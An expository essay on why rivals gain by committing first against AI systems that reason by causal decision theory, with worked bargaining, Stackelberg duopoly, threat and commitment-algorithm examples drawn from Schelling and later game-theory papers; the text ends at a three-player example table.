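# Incentives to commit first against AI systems known to reason causally

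## Causal AI systems, commitments and a worked bargaining example

An AI system that bargains, whether for an owner or for itself, needs a way to choose what to accept and what to refuse. One natural way is to work out what each available act would cause and choose the act with the best results. Philosophers call the theory behind this method causal decision theory, and an AI that reliably chooses this way is a causal AI. It adapts to whatever other parties have already fixed. This is usually sensible, but it can put the AI at a disadvantage when it bargains with a rival, meaning another AI, a firm or a state whose interests partly oppose its own. A rival that knows the AI will adapt can fix a demand in its own favour before the AI acts, leaving the AI to choose the best response to that demand.

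Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by voluntarily and permanently giving up some freedom of choice, because an opponent who sees that the negotiator cannot concede will have to concede instead. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then spent five years watching it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. A causal AI fits the role of Schelling's opponent very well because of how it calculates.

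### Choosing by causal consequences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts from a student who talks himself out of studying for an exam. If he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as if his studying had no bearing on them. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), gave a version of the theory that avoids the mistake and fits into one formula:

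EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

A is an act, and EU(A) is its expected utility, which the agent tries to maximize. Each K is what Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does now. P(K) is the probability the agent gives to K, and U(K & A) is how good the result would be if K were true and the agent did A. The sum runs over every K the agent thinks possible.

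To illustrate the formula, suppose passing is worth 100 to the student and the effort of studying subtracts 10. He gives a 40 per cent chance to "I pass only if I study", 40 per cent to "I pass either way" and 20 per cent to "I fail either way". Studying is then worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 40, so he should study. His original argument left out the first hypothesis, the only one on which studying makes a difference to whether he passes.

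P(K) does not depend on the act A, which matters for bargaining. The act affects how things turn out under each hypothesis, but not which hypothesis is true. *Causal decision theories*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes the procedure in physical terms as taking the universe as it stands at the moment of acting, changing only the act, and running the laws of physics forward. If a rival committed itself yesterday, that commitment is part of the universe under every hypothesis the AI still thinks possible, and nothing the AI does today can change whether it was made.

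This holds even if the rival committed itself only because it foresaw how the AI would react. Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a similar structure. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal reasoner takes both, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. People who take one box tend to leave richer, but their choice is only a sign of what the predictor did earlier. A causal AI likewise treats a rival's commitment as already fixed when it chooses, even if the rival might not have made that commitment against a more stubborn AI.

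An AI's individual acts are distinct from its disposition, which is the way it reliably chooses, including how it responds to demands and threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a defender of causal decision theory can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a one-box disposition before the predictor makes its prediction, and still hold that taking both boxes is the right act afterwards. A rival deciding whether to commit itself cares about the AI's disposition, but the AI is choosing an act once it faces the commitment.

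### Best responses, Chicken and commitment

A player's best response is the act that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other players do or have already committed to. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 for the humiliation and the other scores +1. If neither swerves, they crash and each scores −1,000. The best response to a driver who will go straight is to swerve, since −1 beats −1,000, and the best response to one who will swerve is to go straight. So there is one equilibrium in which the first driver gives way and another in which the second does, and the payoffs alone do not determine which driver gives way. (There is also an equilibrium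 in which both choose at random.)

Now one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other driver watches. She can no longer swerve. He must choose between −1 and −1,000, so he swerves, and she wins even though she has made her car strictly worse. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) uses the same image for agents that give way to any commitment they have learned about.

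A commitment removes or penalises some of one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. Throwing away the wheel removes an option, but Schelling's best-known example uses a penalty. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so won't persuade the seller, who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Before the bet, paying $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off than no deal. After it, paying that price would leave him $4,000 worse off, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and sells for $16,000, unless he is angry enough to keep the house out of spite.

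### The standard example

Suppose that a causal AI and a rival have 100 units to divide, such as money or computing capacity. If neither commits in advance, they settle on the default division of 50 each. Either side can instead commit to accepting no less than 75. If only one side commits before the other acts, that lone committer gets 75 and the other side gets 25. If both commit, their demands add up to 150, so there is no deal. Each side then gets its conflict payoff of 20, and the remaining 60 units go to waste. This is the standard example. Each cell of the table lists the rival's units first and the AI's second.

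| | AI does not commit | AI commits to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival does not commit** | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| **Rival commits to 75** | 75, 25 | 20, 20 |

This game is Chicken with less extreme payoffs. Winning is still better than a tie, a tie is better than losing, and losing is better than a crash. The argument depends on that last difference, which is only 5 units here.

If the rival commits first and the AI sees it happen, the outcomes in the top row of the table are no longer possible. Under every dependency hypothesis that the AI takes seriously, the rival will insist on 75 or no deal. The AI can accept the deal or hold out, either by making its own commitment or by refusing to sign. In the formula, accepting has an expected utility of 25 and holding out has an expected utility of 20, so the AI accepts. It may understand that the rival singled it out because it would accept, but understanding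 this does not increase its payoff from holding out.

The rival can work out these payoffs beforehand. It gets 50 if neither side commits. If it commits, it can expect the AI to accept 25, which leaves 75 for the rival. The committer's gain over its share under the default division is called the transfer, and here it is 25 units, all taken from the AI's half. As long as the AI gives way, the 20 in the bottom corner of the table never occurs and the rival loses nothing by committing, so it commits. It could demand more than 75, as long as the AI still did better by agreeing than by fighting. The table is symmetrical, so an AI that could commit before an equally adaptable rival would have the same reason to do so.

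Announcing in advance that it will reject anything under 50 would not protect the AI if the announcement is only words and the AI still chooses as a causal AI does. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes the general problem with such threats. Their whole value lies in influencing what the other side does, so once the other side has acted, the player who made the threat may have no reason left to carry it out. Here, the rival ignores the announcement, and the AI compares 25 with 20 and accepts the 25.

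Game theorists rule out such empty threats with a requirement called subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. The players' strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never expect to reach. This means no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. The usual way to find such strategies is to solve the last move first and then work backwards, as above with the AI's choice between 25 and 20 and then the rival's choice between 75 and 50. In the version where only the rival can commit, the only outcome that meets the requirement is that the rival commits and the AI takes 25.

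Others can also gain by committing first against people and firms that reason this way. The game theorist's standard rational player maximises its expected payoff given what it predicts the others will do, so it takes the 25 too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a human example in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Stormy has learned of an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmailing him. If he refuses and exposes her, his secret comes out too and both suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this, which gives her a reason to blackmail him. Philosophers disagree about whether paying is rational, but she has that reason as long as he would pay.

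Schwarz also notes that a sufficiently proud Donald would rather take Stormy down with him than pay, and that refusing is then his best response by ordinary causal reasoning. The payoffs therefore have to cover everything a player cares about. An AI whose dislike of being exploited was worth more than 5 units would turn down the 25 and still be a causal AI, but the 25 and the 20 in the standard example already include any such dislike.

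### What the argument needs

The rival's plan works only if the rival knows the AI's disposition, the AI sees the commitment, and the commitment is binding.

The rival must know the AI's disposition because it moves first and has to predict the reply. If it mistakes a stubborn AI for a causal one, it commits, the AI refuses, and the rival gets 20 where it could have had 50. The AI also loses. Stubbornness protects an agent only if others know about it, which is why Schwarz specifies that Donald would be better off if Stormy *knew* him to be irrational.

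The AI can adapt to a commitment only if it sees the commitment before it acts. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a final offer takes effect when signed but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. This outcome corresponds to the 20, 20 cell in the standard example.

The AI may also be unsure whether its rival's commitment is real. Suppose it gives probability *p* to the commitment being real, and expects a bluffing rival to fall back to the default division if the AI holds out. Holding out is then worth 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*) to the AI, while accepting is worth a certain 25. The two are equal at *p* = 5/6, so an AI that is less than about 83 per cent sure of the commitment will hold out. If the commitment is real, both sides then get 20.

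The commitment must bind because of the rival's own payoffs. A rival that merely declares it will take no less than 75 is in the same position as the AI with its announcement. If the AI holds out, the rival would also rather settle for 50 than fight and get 20. A large enough penalty can change this. If the rival forfeits 31 units for settling below 75, it would prefer conflict to an even split (50 − 31 = 19), but it would still accept an offer of 60. To refuse every offer below 75, it needs a forfeit of about 55.

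Even a large forfeit fails if someone can waive it. Schelling recognised this weakness in his own house example. The seller can offer the third party who holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Many separate bets would make this harder, since the seller would have to find and pay off every holder. Schelling also discussed a related contract, in which one side sells the rights to royalties on its output. He imagined institutions that specialise in buying such rights and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

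## What moving first is worth against a predictable opponent

A rival that can bind itself still has to decide what to bind itself to. In the standard example it had only one demand available, but a firm can usually choose among many levels of output, and a state among many tariffs. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set out how to make this choice in a 1934 book on market structure. In his model one player, the leader, commits to an action. The other, the follower, sees the action and plays its best response. The leader's problem is to

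choose x to maximise u(x, b(x))

Here x is the leader's action, b(x) is the follower's best response to x, and u is the leader's payoff. If both players chose at the same time, the leader would take the follower's action as given and choose the best reply to it. By committing first, the leader can also influence the follower's action, because b(x) depends on x.

The follower in this model chooses as a causal AI does, so a rival that knows the AI's payoffs can work out the AI's response b(x) to every possible commitment x before making one.

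### Stackelberg's duopoly

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they produce. If the leader produces x units and the follower y, the follower earns y(120 − x − y), which is highest when y = 60 − x/2. So the follower cuts its output by one unit for every two that the leader adds.

If the firms choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to produce 40. If one firm leads, it can substitute the follower's response into its own profit, which becomes x(60 − x/2), where x is the leader's output. This profit is highest at x = 60, and the follower then produces 30.

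| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose at once** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| **One firm leads** | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |

The leader gains 200 and the follower loses 700, so the harm to a causal AI in the follower's position can be much larger than the rival's incentive to commit. In the standard example, the rival's gain and the AI's loss were both 25 because the total was fixed. Here the leader has to push the price down to make the follower produce less, which benefits customers but reduces the firms' combined profit from 3,200 to 2,700. A rival would pay at most 200 for the ability to commit, while the AI would be 700 better off if the rival lacked it.

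The leader also has to be unable to change its mind. Once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader would earn the most, 2,025, by cutting back to 45. A follower that expected this would not have cut its output to 30, and the firms would end up at 40 each again.

If the follower kept producing 40 against the leader's 60, it would earn 800 instead of 900, and the leader would earn only 1,200. A leader that knew this in advance would produce 40 too, and both would earn 1,600. Being known to hold its output at 40 is therefore worth 700 to the follower, but actually doing so after the leader has committed to 60 costs it 100. A causal AI compares only the 800 and the 900, so it cuts its output.

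Many real commitments are looser than a fixed number. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to a range of actions. If the available ranges are separate intervals that together cover everything the leader could do, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none. In the duopoly, a firm that could promise only "at least 50 units" would produce exactly 50, the follower would produce 35, and the leader would earn 1,750. A rival facing a causal AI can therefore get most of the benefit of full commitment from a fairly crude one.

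### Binding oneself as bargaining power

Stackelberg's firms have a single equilibrium to fall back on if neither of them commits. Bargainers often have nothing of the kind. Schelling started his essay, which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), from the fact that many different agreements are usually better for both sides than no deal. In the standard example these are all the splits that give each side more than 20 units. Whichever of them one side insists on, the other knows that it would take less rather than lose the deal, and the same is true in reverse. Neither can work out where the other will stop. (The standard example avoids this difficulty by assuming a default division of 50 each.)

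In Schelling's account, two sides reach a deal when one gives in because it believes the other won't. A side that binds itself gains bargaining power because it makes that belief true. Intelligence, money and the capacity to absorb losses may not help. If a man knocks on the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because he looks more likely to do it. A very capable causal AI is at a disadvantage because everyone expects it to respond sensibly to a bad situation.

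Schelling set aside the practical difficulties of commitment by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, the first firm offer ends the bargaining, so each has a reason to make it first. He then supposed that only some people are bound this way. Their stated price is a final offer, while both sides know that anyone else's price is still open to bargaining. A causal AI that cannot bind itself is in the same position as the people who are not bound, even if it argues well.

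Schelling thought real negotiators use weaker versions of this all the time. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that management can see the officials would lose their jobs if they settled for less than $2. An American administration negotiates under a law that Congress won't be back in time to change. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Negotiators can also send an agent with instructions that nobody can change before the deadline. A firm could use a software agent this way against a causal AI, provided the AI could see that the instructions were fixed.

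He also noted limits to this. One side may have much easier access to means of commitment than the other, and even the people involved are often unsure how firm a commitment is. A negotiator can also commit to a position beyond what the other side is able to concede. If a rival in the standard example commits to 85, the AI is left with 15, which is less than its conflict payoff of 20. The AI will predictably refuse, so its predictability doesn't protect the rival from this mistake.

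### Committing to probabilities

The leader can sometimes do better by committing to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its actions, than by committing to a single action. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows this with a small game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
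| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does, so if both choose at once, the follower expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower still prefers Right, which gives it 0.51 on average against 0.49 for Left, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. By moving the probabilities closer to one half each, the leader can get as close to 2.5 as it likes.

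The follower must see the probabilities before it acts, but it must not see which action is drawn. If the leader drew an action at random and then committed to it, the follower would respond to that action, and the leader could never average more than the 2 it gets from Down. Committing to probabilities works in practice for guard patrols. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that an attacker can watch the defender repeatedly and learn how often it takes each action. Researchers have applied the idea to security at Los Angeles airport and to US Coast Guard patrols. An AI that deals with the same firm thousands of times could learn the firm's probabilities in the same way.

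von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general result about two-player games in which the leader can commit to mixed strategies. The leader's possible equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the game in which both choose at once. The intuition is simple. The leader could always commit to its own part of any Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part would still be a best response. So the leader can match what it would have got there, and may find something better.

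The phrase "as a set" accounts for ties. If the follower is indifferent between two replies, it might pick the one worse for the leader. The leader can often prevent this by shifting its probabilities slightly, as with the 0.49 and 0.51 above. Where it can't, its payoff may fall anywhere in a range, but Conitzer reports that this range is still more favourable than the corresponding range for Nash equilibria.

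The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. A traffic light does this for drivers at a crossing. In the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, both the follower and the leader must be willing to obey. If the leader has already committed, only the follower must be willing. Because commitment removes a condition, it can't make the leader's best available outcome worse.

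A rival's reason to commit against a causal AI isn't limited to Chicken. In any two-player game where the rival knows the AI's payoffs and can commit to probabilities that the AI sees, the best commitment does at least as well as not committing, except in some cases where the AI is indifferent between responses. It may do no better, though, and being able to randomise sometimes doesn't help. In the standard example, the AI already gives way when the rival is certain to demand 75, so any chance of settling for 50 would lower the rival's average payoff.

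### Finding the best commitment

A leader with several actions has infinitely many mixtures to choose from. Trying out a grid of them soon becomes hopeless. With ten actions and probabilities in steps of 1 per cent, there are already more than four trillion mixtures. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, found a much faster method, which turns the problem around and starts from the follower's actions:

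1. Pick one of the follower's actions.
2. Among all the leader's mixtures to which that action is a best response, find the one that pays the leader most.
3. Repeat this for each of the follower's other actions, and keep the mixture with the highest payoff.

In the small game above, let p be the probability that the leader plays Up. If p is at least 1/2, Left is a best response and the leader gets p, which is highest at p = 1, for a payoff of 1. If p is at most 1/2, Right is a best response and the leader gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2, for a payoff of 2.5. The leader therefore commits to an even mixture, assuming that the follower breaks the tie by playing Right.

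Step 2 is a linear program, meaning that its goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve it in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the game. No equally fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and Conitzer says that computer scientists have generally given up looking for one because of what they have proved about the problem's difficulty. A rival therefore faces an easier computation if it can commit against a causal AI than if the two have to guess each other's choices.

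Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that the leader's problem becomes NP-hard once there are three players or the leader is unsure which of several types of follower it faces. Nobody expects a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems. A rival that can't tell a causal AI from a stubborn one faces this harder problem, although it could still solve it if there are only a few types and actions.

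*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies games in which the leader can commit both to a strategy and to transferring some of its own payoff, depending on the outcome. A rival that can make such transfers can reward a causal AI for the reply the rival wants, as well as constrain the AI by committing to a strategy first.

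### When going first is no advantage

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match, and loses a dollar if they differ. If a player commits to heads and lets a causal AI see it, the AI will adapt by choosing whichever side wins, so the player loses for certain. Without the commitment, the player could have broken even on average.

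In matching pennies, committing to a fifty-fifty mixture does no harm, because knowing the probabilities doesn't help the other player, but it brings no advantage either. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss, and John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the best mixed commitment in any two-player zero-sum game is worth exactly as much as simultaneous play. A rival can take something from a causal AI by committing first only if some outcome is bad for both of them, such as the conflict that destroys 60 units in the standard example.

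In price competition, committing first can raise both firms' profits, but the follower's by more. Suppose two firms make similar products at no cost, and each sells 84 units, minus its own price, plus half of the other firm's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 56 and earn 3,136. If one firm commits first, it charges 60, and the follower's best response is 57, slightly below the leader's price but still above 56. The leader then earns 3,150 and the follower 3,249.

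The leader still earns more than it would with simultaneous choice, as expected from von Stengel and Zamir's result, but it gains 14 while the follower gains 113. Both firms want one of them to go first, but each would rather follow. In *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985), Esther Gal-Or found that, between identical players, the leader earns more than the follower if the best response to a higher choice is to choose lower, as with output, and less if it is to choose higher, as with these prices.

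Bargaining works like competition over output. The more a rival demands, the less a causal AI can sensibly ask for, so the rival gains at the AI's expense. When an AI competes on price, it may instead benefit if its competitor commits first, and the competitor has little reason to hurry.

### When the AI cannot see the commitment clearly

In Stackelberg's model, the follower sees exactly what the leader has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation can eliminate the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a game very similar to Bagwell's example, with payoffs in German marks. The leader can expand or hold back, and the follower can yield or stand firm.

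| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets 1.60 more from holding back than from expanding, whatever the follower does. So if both choose at once, the leader holds back, the follower stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader expands, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80.

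Now suppose that the follower receives a signal of the leader's move which is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader expands for certain. In such an equilibrium the follower would expect expansion, so it would treat a signal that the leader had held back as an error and yield anyway. But a leader that knows the follower will yield whatever the signal does better to hold back and collect 6.40. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where the leader holds back and the follower stands firm, ignoring the signal. The same reasoning works if the error rate is one in a million.

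van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, close to Stackelberg's outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1 per cent noise, the leader expands with probability 0.99. The follower always yields after an "expanded" signal and yields about 49 per cent of the time after a "held back" signal. Because the leader really does hold back now and then, a "held back" signal is equally likely to be true or false, and the follower is willing to randomise. The leader averages about 4.78, almost all of the 4.80 it would get if the follower could see perfectly. With 10 per cent noise it still averages 4.60.

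There is also a third equilibrium, close to the outcome without commitment, so the theory has to say which one the players will reach. The selection method in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* picks the one that favours the leader. Huck and Müller put the question to 120 economics students in Berlin, in three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise the number rose from 7 to 14. When another 22 students played ten rounds with 10 per cent noise, 9 of the 11 leaders expanded in each of the last three. (In the group with no noise some leaders passed up their advantage, which the experimenters put down largely to boredom.)

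The followers made this possible by mostly trusting the signal. They stood firm after an "expanded" signal in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned to rely on that trust. This is good evidence that Bagwell's prediction fails for people with some practice at a simple game. It doesn't settle what an AI would do, since an AI might follow the equilibrium argument more strictly than students do.

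A causal AI's response to a signal of the leader's move depends on how sure it already was of that move. In this game the follower should yield if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to have expanded. When the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a "held back" signal changes the AI's mind unless it was already more than 99 per cent sure that the leader would expand. Bagwell's argument therefore holds only if the AI trusts its prediction of the rival more than its own observations. An AI with ordinary doubts will respond to what it sees, which is enough for the rival to gain by committing first.

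Besides noise, the cost of observing the leader may be an obstacle. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost can wipe out the value of commitment in many standard games. The logic is similar to that for noise. A follower that is certain what the leader will do won't incur the cost of checking, and a leader that nobody checks has no influence. The advantage returns if the players are boundedly rational and sometimes make mistakes, and it can also return if they are fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that if the follower can pay for a more or less precise signal, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps the full value of its commitment.

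An AI that can't observe its rival at all may be better off, as long as the rival knows this. In the duopoly, a follower known to be unable to see the leader's output earns 1,600 instead of 900. Schelling similarly argued that a party known to be unreachable by messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it from making its own.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that with more than two players, arbitrarily small noise can eliminate some outcomes of the noise-free game. At least one outcome always survives approximately, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, but a rival facing several AIs can't assume that the surviving outcome is the one it was aiming for.

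Noise reduces the value of moving first less in the standard example than in Bagwell's. He showed that with noise, the equilibria without randomising are the same as if both sides had chosen at once, and a 75–25 split in the rival's favour is already one of those. If the AI is going to give way, the rival does better by committing, so it has no reason to hold back secretly. However, the opposite split, with 75 for the AI, is also an equilibrium. An AI that was almost certain the rival hadn't committed would dismiss a signal that it had, and commit to 75 itself. But if the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an AI that initially gave the rival's commitment even a 5 per cent chance would accept the 25 on seeing the signal.

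## Threats and other conditional commitments

The commitments discussed so far each fix a single action, such as demanding 75 units or producing 60. A rival can also commit to a rule for how it will respond to whatever the AI does. Such a rule can benefit the rival even when the AI has to act first, a case in which committing to a single action would gain it nothing.

### Threats, promises and warnings

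In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguishes ordinary commitments, which are a way of moving first, from threats, which are commitments about how to move second. A threat involves doing something the threatener would rather not do when the time comes. If the threatener would want to do it anyway, as when a landowner says he will call the police on a trespasser, Schelling calls it a warning. A warning needs no commitment because it only conveys true information.

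Suppose the causal AI and the rival still have 100 units to divide, but the AI must now propose the split, offering the rival either 25 or 75. The rival then accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves each side with its conflict payoff of 20. If nobody has committed, the AI offers 25 and keeps 75, because the rival would get only 20 by refusing. The rival can't do better by committing to the same response whatever the offer. Committing to accept changes nothing, and committing to refuse leaves both sides with 20. But if the rival commits to refuse 25 and accept 75, the AI offers 75, because it then keeps 25 instead of getting 20. The threat gains the rival 50 units without having to be carried out.

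Schelling argued that a threat can be plausible even if it would hurt the threatener more than the threatened side. For example, a driver can threaten to smash his new car into an old one. Some game theorists held that the threatened side must stand to lose more, a claim Slantchev (2014) also rejects in *Credible Commitments*. A causal AI compares what it gets by complying with what it gets by refusing, so the rival's own losses matter to it only as a reason to doubt that the rival is really bound to carry out the threat.

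A promise is a pledge to reward the other side for doing what one wants. Schelling points out that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. The legal "right" to be sued helps corporations borrow, because nobody would lend to a company without it. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. Threats often include a promise as well, since the victim has to believe that complying will spare it. In the example above, this promise needs no separate commitment, because the rival wants to accept 75.

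Conditional commitments can therefore help both sides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. A player who simply commits to cooperate gives the other no reason to do the same. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, describe an earlier result that mutual cooperation becomes a stable equilibrium if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) extends the idea to players who commit to a full plan for answering the others' actions, and finds that they can reach efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. (Another proposal, safe Pareto improvements, uses conditional commitments to make failed bargaining less costly for everyone.)

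### The coin game

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates threats with a small game. Player 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation, which is infinitely bad for both. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out the threat. Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 can first bind itself to trigger annihilation unless it receives the coin, player 2 hands the coin over and the payoffs are reversed.

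Player 1 takes no risk here, because it knows that player 2 will comply. If each side would lose 1,000 from annihilation instead of an infinite amount, player 1 would be risking 1,000 to gain 1. The threat would then be worth making only if player 1 was more than about 99.9 per cent sure of compliance. Few human opponents are that predictable, but a causal AI might be if its rival knows its payoffs.

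The model behind this game comes from *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), which considers smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Once deployed, a smart contract runs automatically, and its creator no longer controls it. The model represents a game as a tree of possible moves and a commitment as a cut, which removes some of the committer's own branches before play starts. In the coin game, player 1 removes the option of doing nothing if player 2 keeps the coin. A cut must leave at least one move at every point. However complicated a program is, the other players only need to know which moves it leaves open.

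Several players may commit in turn. Each sees the earlier commitments and can make its own depend on later ones. For example, a rival that commits first can adopt a rule such as "if the AI commits to X, I will do Y".

### Which outcomes a first committer can bring about

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also found a fast way to work out what a first committer can achieve when two players can commit and each sees every earlier move. Their algorithm starts at the end of the game and works back. At each point it builds a list, called the inducible region, of the outcomes that player 1, the first committer, could bring about from there. Landis and Schwartzbach give a simplified version for games with only two players:

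1. At an ending, the list contains only that outcome.
2. Where player 2 chooses between two branches, player 1 can bring about an outcome on one branch's list if the other branch's list contains something player 2 likes less. Player 1 binds itself to deliver the worse outcome if player 2 takes the wrong branch.
3. Where player 1 chooses, everything on either branch's list stays available. Player 1 can also bring about any ending further down the tree that player 2 prefers to something on those lists. It does so by demanding that player 2 commit in advance to its part in that ending, and by binding itself to deliver the worse outcome otherwise.

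At the start of the game, player 1 picks its favourite outcome from the final list.

In symbols, let each outcome x give x₁ to player 1 and x₂ to player 2, and define

threaten(A, B) = {x in A : y₂ < x₂ for some y in B}

These are the outcomes in A that player 2 prefers to at least one outcome in B. Let I_L and I_R be the lists for the left and right branches, and E the set of all endings below the current point. The list I at each point is then:

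- at an ending x: I = {x}
- where player 2 chooses: I = threaten(I_L, I_R) ∪ threaten(I_R, I_L)
- where player 1 chooses: I = I_L ∪ I_R ∪ threaten(E, I_L ∪ I_R)

We can apply this to the proposal example with the rival as player 1, listing its units first. On the left branch the AI offers 25, and the rival can accept, for (25, 75), or refuse, for (20, 20). On the right branch the AI offers 75, and the rival can accept, for (75, 25), or refuse, again for (20, 20). Because the rival chooses the ending on each branch, each branch's list contains both endings. The AI chooses between the branches. The outcome (75, 25) goes on the final list because it gives the AI 25, more than the 20 the rival can threaten on the left. The outcome (25, 75) also goes on the list because it gives the AI 75, more than the 20 the rival can threaten on the right. But (20, 20) is left off because the rival can't threaten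 the AI with anything worse. The final list is (25, 75) and (75, 25), and the rival picks the second.

The running time grows with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of endings, whereas checking every possible cut would take exponential time. A rival that knows a causal AI's payoffs can therefore find its best threat quickly, even in a fairly large game.

### Why the order of commitments matters

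Landis and Schwartzbach use the letters of last resort to show what happens when commitments can depend on one another. In these secret letters, each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate may deter an attack, even though retaliating after one would be pointless. But suppose enemy spies can read the letter, and the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. An order to retaliate would then bring on an attack, while an order not to retaliate would leave Britain exposed. If Britain instead commits first, it can get the enemy to order no retaliation by promising to do the same and threatening to attack pre-emptively otherwise.

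The same problem could arise when an AI tries to protect itself. Suppose it plans to commit to refusing anything below 50. A rival that commits first can bind itself to make no deal if the AI makes that commitment, and to insist on 75 if it doesn't. The AI then gets 20 if it commits and 25 if it doesn't, so a causal AI doesn't commit.

Third parties can also change the result, as in the following game from the same paper, played by a rival, an AI and a bystander. The rival first goes left or right. If it goes left, the bystander chooses how the game ends, and if it goes right, the AI does. The numbers rank the four endings for each player, from 0 (worst) to 3 (best).

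| | Rival | AI | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival left, bystander left** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Rival left, bystander right** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Rival right, AI left** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Rival right, AI right** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

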